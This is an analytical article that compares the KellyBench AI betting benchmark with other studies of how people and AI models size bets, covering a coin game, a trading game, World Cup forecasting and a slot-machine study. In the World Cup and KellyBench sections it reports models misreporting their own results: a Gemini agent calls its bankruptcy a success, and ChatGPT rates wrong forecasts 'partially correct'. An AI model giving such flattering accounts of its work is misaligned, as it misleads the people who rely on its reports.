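Pitcan's goals model was better calibrated than the market for home wins, with probabilities closer to how often home teams won. It lost to the market because it separated likely home wins from unlikely ones less well. A KellyBench agent that checks only whether its 40% forecasts come true 40% of the time could therefore pass the check and still have no edge.

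These results weaken Grady and colleagues' hope that agents could find an edge by blending their models with the odds. They don't rule out such an edge, because Pitcan studied a different league and used only team-level models. Pitcan also took most of the odds from Pinnacle, a bookmaker known for accurate odds, while KellyBench used odds from the middle of the range.

If the odds were unbeatable, the agents' failure to make a profit isn't evidence that they forecast poorly. But large stakes would be harder to defend, because the right stake on every match would have been the smallest one allowed.

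The rules may have pushed the agents towards betting anyway. General Reasoning required a bet every matchday so that agents would work on their models instead of sitting out the season, and an agent could reasonably infer that it should look for bets. But the rules also allowed agents to protect the bankroll with penny bets, and Grady and colleagues describe only one run in which an agent settled on them because it had found no edge.

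## How models and people sized stakes in other tests

KellyBench's agents had to forecast football matches, size their bets and operate software for hundreds of steps, so a lost bankroll could have several causes. Other researchers have given AI models and people betting tasks without some of these difficulties. In the simplest tasks, players know the exact chance of winning.

### People betting on a biased coin

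Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes, long enough for about 300 flips. Most were finance and economics students or young finance professionals. The researchers told them, in bold in the instructions, that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could stake any part of their balance on heads or tails at even money, and kept what they had at the end, up to $250. They learned the cap's size only when they came close to it.

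The Kelly stake is 20% of the balance (2 × 0.6 − 1), always on heads. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time.

Only 21% of the real players reached it. A third finished with less than they started with, and 28% went bust, which Haghani and Dewey define as finishing with less than $2. A player who bet 20% of their money on heads in all 300 flips would have less than a 1% chance of finishing that low.

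Players staked 15% of their balance on average, but most varied their stakes erratically, and 18 of the 61 staked everything on a single flip. Some raised their stakes after losses to win the money back. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, although a bet on tails loses 20 cents per dollar on average.

The experiment shows that bad bet sizing alone can ruin a player who has a large edge and knows the odds exactly. It also shows that a KellyBench agent's usual stake is a poor measure of its risk of ruin, because losing one all-in bet wipes out the bankroll however moderate the other bets were. The share of people who went bust is close to the 24% of KellyBench runs that ended in ruin, but probably by coincidence, because the coin players had a 20% edge on every flip and the agents probably had none.

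Betting more than the Kelly stake isn't always a mistake. In *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, Viswanathan (2016) points out that the players had money outside the game. Someone with logarithmic utility, $25 in the game and $100 elsewhere should stake 20% of the total $125 on a final flip, which is the full $25. Early in the session, an all-in bet also risks losing the chance to bet on later profitable flips. With the $250 cap, a player who opens by staking everything can expect at most 0.6 × $250, or $150, while Haghani and Dewey value steady betting at just under $240. Outside wealth doesn't justify betting on tails either. The argument from outside wealth doesn't apply to KellyBench agents, because their reward depends only on the bankroll.

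Only 5 of the 61 players had heard of the Kelly criterion, so ignorance could explain much of their bad staking. Nearly every model in KellyBench described the rule, so the models' bad staking needs another explanation.

### Models that knew the rule and still overbet

Bell, Haghani and White (2026) later tried the coin game on AI models. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, they report that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all explained how to play it well, using the Kelly criterion. They then gave the same models a trading game.

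In the trading game, a player sees 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, with any mention of market movements blacked out. The player sees each page a day early, bets on whether US shares and government bonds will rise or fall, and can borrow money to bet more. Each model started with $1 million and played ten times. Its instructions were to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor.

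Bell and colleagues judged the bets by the Sharpe ratio, which is how much the average return exceeds that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. For a Kelly bettor, the best standard deviation roughly equals the Sharpe ratio. Most investors are more cautious and should take only a quarter to a half of that risk. By this standard, the basic versions of all four models bet far too much.

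The table compares each model's risk with the Kelly amount, calculated from the average and standard deviation of its daily returns. A value of 1 is full Kelly. The average final wealth is in brackets.

| Model | Basic version | High-reasoning version | After reading a book on bet sizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 ($2.59m) | 0.4 ($3.34m) | 0.1 ($1.37m) |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 ($1.47m) | 0.8 ($2.76m) | 0.1 ($1.20m) |
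| Grok | 2.7 ($0.97m) | – | 0.4 ($1.12m) |
| Gemini | 15 ($0.49m) | 3.4 ($0.53m) | 0.5 ($1.30m) |

The results fit the theory that growth turns negative above about twice the Kelly stake. Every entry that bet more than twice Kelly lost money, and all those below that level made money. Gemini's basic version averaged a 1% daily return but lost half its wealth, because its bets were so large that the swings outweighed the gains.

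The basic versions of Claude and ChatGPT took about the right amount of risk by KellyBench's standard of log growth, but too much for the cautious investor they were told to imitate. This comparison favors them because it uses the edge their guesses turned out to have, which they couldn't have known in advance.

The last column shows the results when the models had the text of Haghani and White's book on investment sizing. All four cut their bets sharply, while the share of market moves they guessed correctly stayed about the same. Gemini and Grok went from a loss to a profit. Claude and ChatGPT made less than they did without the book because they cut their bets to about a tenth of the Kelly amount.

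The trading game gives clearer evidence than KellyBench's trial with the scoring rubric because the guidance changed the stakes but left the forecasts almost unchanged. KellyBench's trial couldn't separate the effect of better forecasts from that of smaller stakes.

The trading game supports Grady and colleagues' view that models can know a staking rule without applying it. The game doesn't involve long sequences of software commands, which suggests that technical trouble isn't the only reason models fail to apply the rule. But every play used the same 15 days, so luck on a few of those days affected all ten results. The models may also have remembered how markets moved on those dates. Bell and colleagues checked for this in the reasoning of every model except Grok.

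People also did badly at this game. In an earlier experiment, about 120 finance-trained adults each received $50 of real money to play it. Advisor Perspectives' *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) reports that they guessed the direction correctly only 51.5% of the time, about half lost money, and one in six went bust. A small group of very successful professional traders did much better, and most sized their bets sensibly.

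### Bets at even odds in a made-up currency

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) gave models an easier staking problem. Three models bet on whether six other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. Each bettor started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin. There were four rounds of 150 bets, with stakes of 1 to 100,000 coins per bet at even money. A bettor's total stakes in a round could not exceed its current bankroll.

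The bettors were Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, with three runs each. None of them lost money in any round, and the average final bankroll was 6.7 million coins. Larger stakes correlated with more accurate predictions.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct | Edge at even money (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% | 48% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% | 52% |
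| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% | 78% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% | 98% |

Todasco found that Qwen behaved most like a Kelly bettor, with large stakes on easy questions for strong models and tiny stakes where it was unsure. But it was inconsistent, and in one run it staked a single coin on every bet in the first round. Grok and Mistral also used the full range of stakes but sometimes bet much more or less than a question's difficulty justified.

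Timing may explain part of the pattern in the table. Average bankrolls had more than quadrupled by the start of the last round, which allowed larger stakes. Accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, as the models learned who made mistakes. Grouping the bets by share of the bankroll would give a fairer test.

These results show that models can size stakes sensibly when the problem is simple. At even money, the edge is 2*p* − 1, so a bettor who stakes more when more confident also stakes more when the edge is larger. This doesn't hold for football odds, which already reflect how likely each team is to win. Even the least accurate bets here had an edge of 48%, far above anything available in the Premier League, so the test is weak evidence of how models behave when most of their apparent edges are false.

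In three runs, the models' stakes exceeded the limit for a round by about 0.2%, or 2,000 coins on a bankroll of a million. The models had tracked their wins and losses correctly but added up their planned stakes wrongly. Todasco concludes that software should enforce such limits, as KellyBench does when it rejects a stake larger than the bankroll. A fourth model, Kimi K2 Thinking, repeatedly stalled and never finished a run with bets, so Todasco replaced it with Qwen. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, also had technical failures in KellyBench.

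*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) used the Kelly formula to calculate stakes from models' forecasts in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The models didn't choose the stakes, so they couldn't misapply the formula. Many still had returns of −100%, because the formula treated every disagreement with the market as a real edge. This supports the explanation that false edges can destroy a bankroll even when the staking code works.

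### World Cup bets with a new budget for every match

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on matches that hadn't been played yet, so the results couldn't have been in their training data. The day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and chose a stake of up to $100 in virtual money. Of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested in KellyBench, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the Claude and GPT models tested there.

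The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the bookmakers', but their betting results differed widely. The table gives calculated mean stakes and the correlation between each model's stakes and its confidence in its pick. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative correlation means the model staked more when it was less confident.

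| Model | Bets placed | Mean stake | Profit per dollar staked | Correlation of stake with confidence | Bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | 0.85 | 5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | 0.53 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | 0.54 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | −0.20 | 58% |

Ding and colleagues describe Grok's stakes as similar to Kelly stakes, but the evidence for this is weak. A Kelly stake depends on the edge and the odds, and a bet that is likely to win can still have no edge. For example, a 60% chance at odds of 1.5 has an edge of −10%, so the Kelly stake is zero, while a 30% chance at odds of 4.0 has an edge of 20% and a Kelly stake of 6.7%. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap between its probability and the market's.

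Claude's negative correlation isn't necessarily a staking error either. It staked more on draws and underdogs that it thought the market had underrated, which is what a bettor looking for an edge should do if its probabilities are right. Its bets against the favourite lost 24% of the money staked, so many of those edges were probably false. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem in KellyBench when it backed Burnley against Manchester City.

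Favourites also did unusually well at this tournament. A bettor who put $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, or 10% of the money staked, without forecasting anything. Grok made about the same profit per dollar staked, and 95% of its bets were on favourites. The difference between Grok's and Claude's results, calculated as if the bets were independent, is a little under two standard errors, so luck could explain much of it.

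Ding and colleagues write that all four models lost money betting against the market, which is wrong for Grok. Their results table shows that Grok made a 33% profit on such bets, although it placed only five, which is too few to matter.

Each match came with a new $100 and no loss reduced later budgets, so Gemini's mean stake of $84 was less reckless than it looks. Like Kelly's gambler with a dollar to bet each week, the models would have made the most money on average by staking the full $100 on any bet with a positive edge and nothing on the rest. Gemini's decision to bet on all but one of the matches was more doubtful, because its probabilities were so close to the market's that the bookmaker's margin would have cancelled many of its edges.

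The same habit would quickly lose most of a single bankroll. Given Gemini's win rate of 63% and average odds of about 1.64, a bettor who staked 84% of the bankroll each time would typically have less than 2% of it left after ten bets. The study doesn't test ruin, because it can't show whether Gemini would have staked less when betting from a single bankroll.

It does support the view that AI bettors generally have trouble forecasting better than the market. The market had the best Brier score, although Grok and Claude had slightly lower log losses. The models could look up team news, which KellyBench agents lacked, so missing information alone doesn't explain why models struggle to beat bookmakers.

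The models also rated their own forecasts after each match. When its top pick was wrong, Gemini rated its forecast incorrect 86% of the time, but ChatGPT did so only 36% of the time and usually rated it "partially correct". A Gemini agent in KellyBench described its bankruptcy as a success, so a model that admits one wrong forecast may still not summarize a whole season honestly.

### A losing game and the freedom to change the stake

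Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether models would stop playing a game that loses money on average. They gave models $100 and a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake with a 30% chance, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. The models could stop at any time, and a player who knows the odds should not play at all. The NeurIPS 2026 version covers six models, all older or smaller than those in KellyBench, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

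In half of the games, every bet was $10. In the rest, the model chose a stake between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, with 32 sets of instructions. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of the fixed-bet games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5% to 72% of the games in which it chose the stake.

The conditions in this comparison differ in several ways. Losing $100 takes at least ten losing $10 bets, but can take only one $100 bet. About two-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcies came from one large opening bet. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B that added one freedom at a time.

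| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Mean stake | Bet again after a first loss | Mean rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 every round | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

Neither letting the model choose its stake once nor raising the maximum stake had much effect on how often it went bankrupt. Bankruptcies rose sharply when the model could choose again after each result. Larger bets can't explain the rise, because the model's average stake was slightly smaller than when it chose only once. The model went bankrupt because it always bet again after its first loss and kept playing a losing game.

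The same change raised bankruptcy from 1% to 15% for another small model, Gemma 2 9B. In both models, part of the difference arose because they often refused to play when the stake was fixed at $70. The follow-up also doesn't fully separate chasing losses from continuing to play, since the option of a smaller bet makes it easier to stay in the game. In the main experiment, however, models that chose their stakes increased the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58% after a single loss. With fixed bets, the share rose by only 10%, and that rise came from the shrinking balance.

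The models still often went bankrupt when the instructions gave both the payout and the chance of winning, from which they could work out the average loss. Bankruptcy became much rarer when the instructions stated outright that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose their own stakes up to $70, the bankruptcy rate then fell from 82% to 47% for Llama and from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

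Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of goals in a separate investment game in which every risky option lost money on average. The bankruptcy rate rose from 19% to 36% when the instructions asked models to set their own target, and models often raised the target as they played. An instruction to maximize the reward had no such effect in this game, which makes it less likely that KellyBench's similar instruction caused reckless betting by itself.

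The slot-machine study supports one explanation of KellyBench's losses, that models keep betting when they have no edge. The closest match in KellyBench is the bankrupt Gemini run that accepted bets with an estimated edge as low as −10%, which was also the slot machine's edge. The study can't show whether models bet on edges they wrongly believe they have, because its models had nothing to forecast.

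The slot-machine paper's main finding also doesn't transfer directly to KellyBench. Fixed bets protected the slot-machine players because a player who disliked the stake could leave. A KellyBench agent has to bet every matchday, and the one that fixed its stakes at £10 went bankrupt. Kelly staking also requires the freedom to change the stake. The closest a KellyBench agent could come to quitting was to bet pennies, as one GPT-5.4 agent did.

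There isn't enough evidence to say whether KellyBench agents chased their losses. At least one, an Opus agent, cut its stakes after a series of losses. To find out, researchers could compare the share of its bankroll that each agent staked after winning and losing matchdays. They would need to treat fixed stakes in pounds separately, because a fixed stake is a larger share of the bankroll after any loss.

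### Whether a model's appetite for risk carries over

If reckless staking in KellyBench reflects a lasting trait of a model, it should appear in other tasks too. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues had leading models, including three from KellyBench, trade currencies in live markets. According to the University of Hong Kong, Gemini 3.1 Pro borrowed heavily and suffered some of the larger falls, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, which limited its gains and losses. Both results match KellyBench, but Kimi K2.5, which had the worst average return in KellyBench, managed its risk more carefully and made the highest return of any model in the currency test.

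Kimi's result suggests that its KellyBench losses came at least partly from problems specific to that test, such as malformed commands and outdated statistics. But the currency test lasted only six weeks, so the ranking by profit could easily be luck. A model's borrowing is better evidence of its attitude to risk, because the model directly controls how much it borrows.

Gemini models took large risks in most of these tests. They bet the most relative to their edge in the trading game, had the highest average stake on the slot machine and staked the most per match at the World Cup, although the World Cup's rules made large stakes reasonable. The tests used three different versions of Gemini, and each test measured risk differently. Even so, the pattern is consistent enough that Gemini's three bankruptcies in KellyBench look like more than bad luck.
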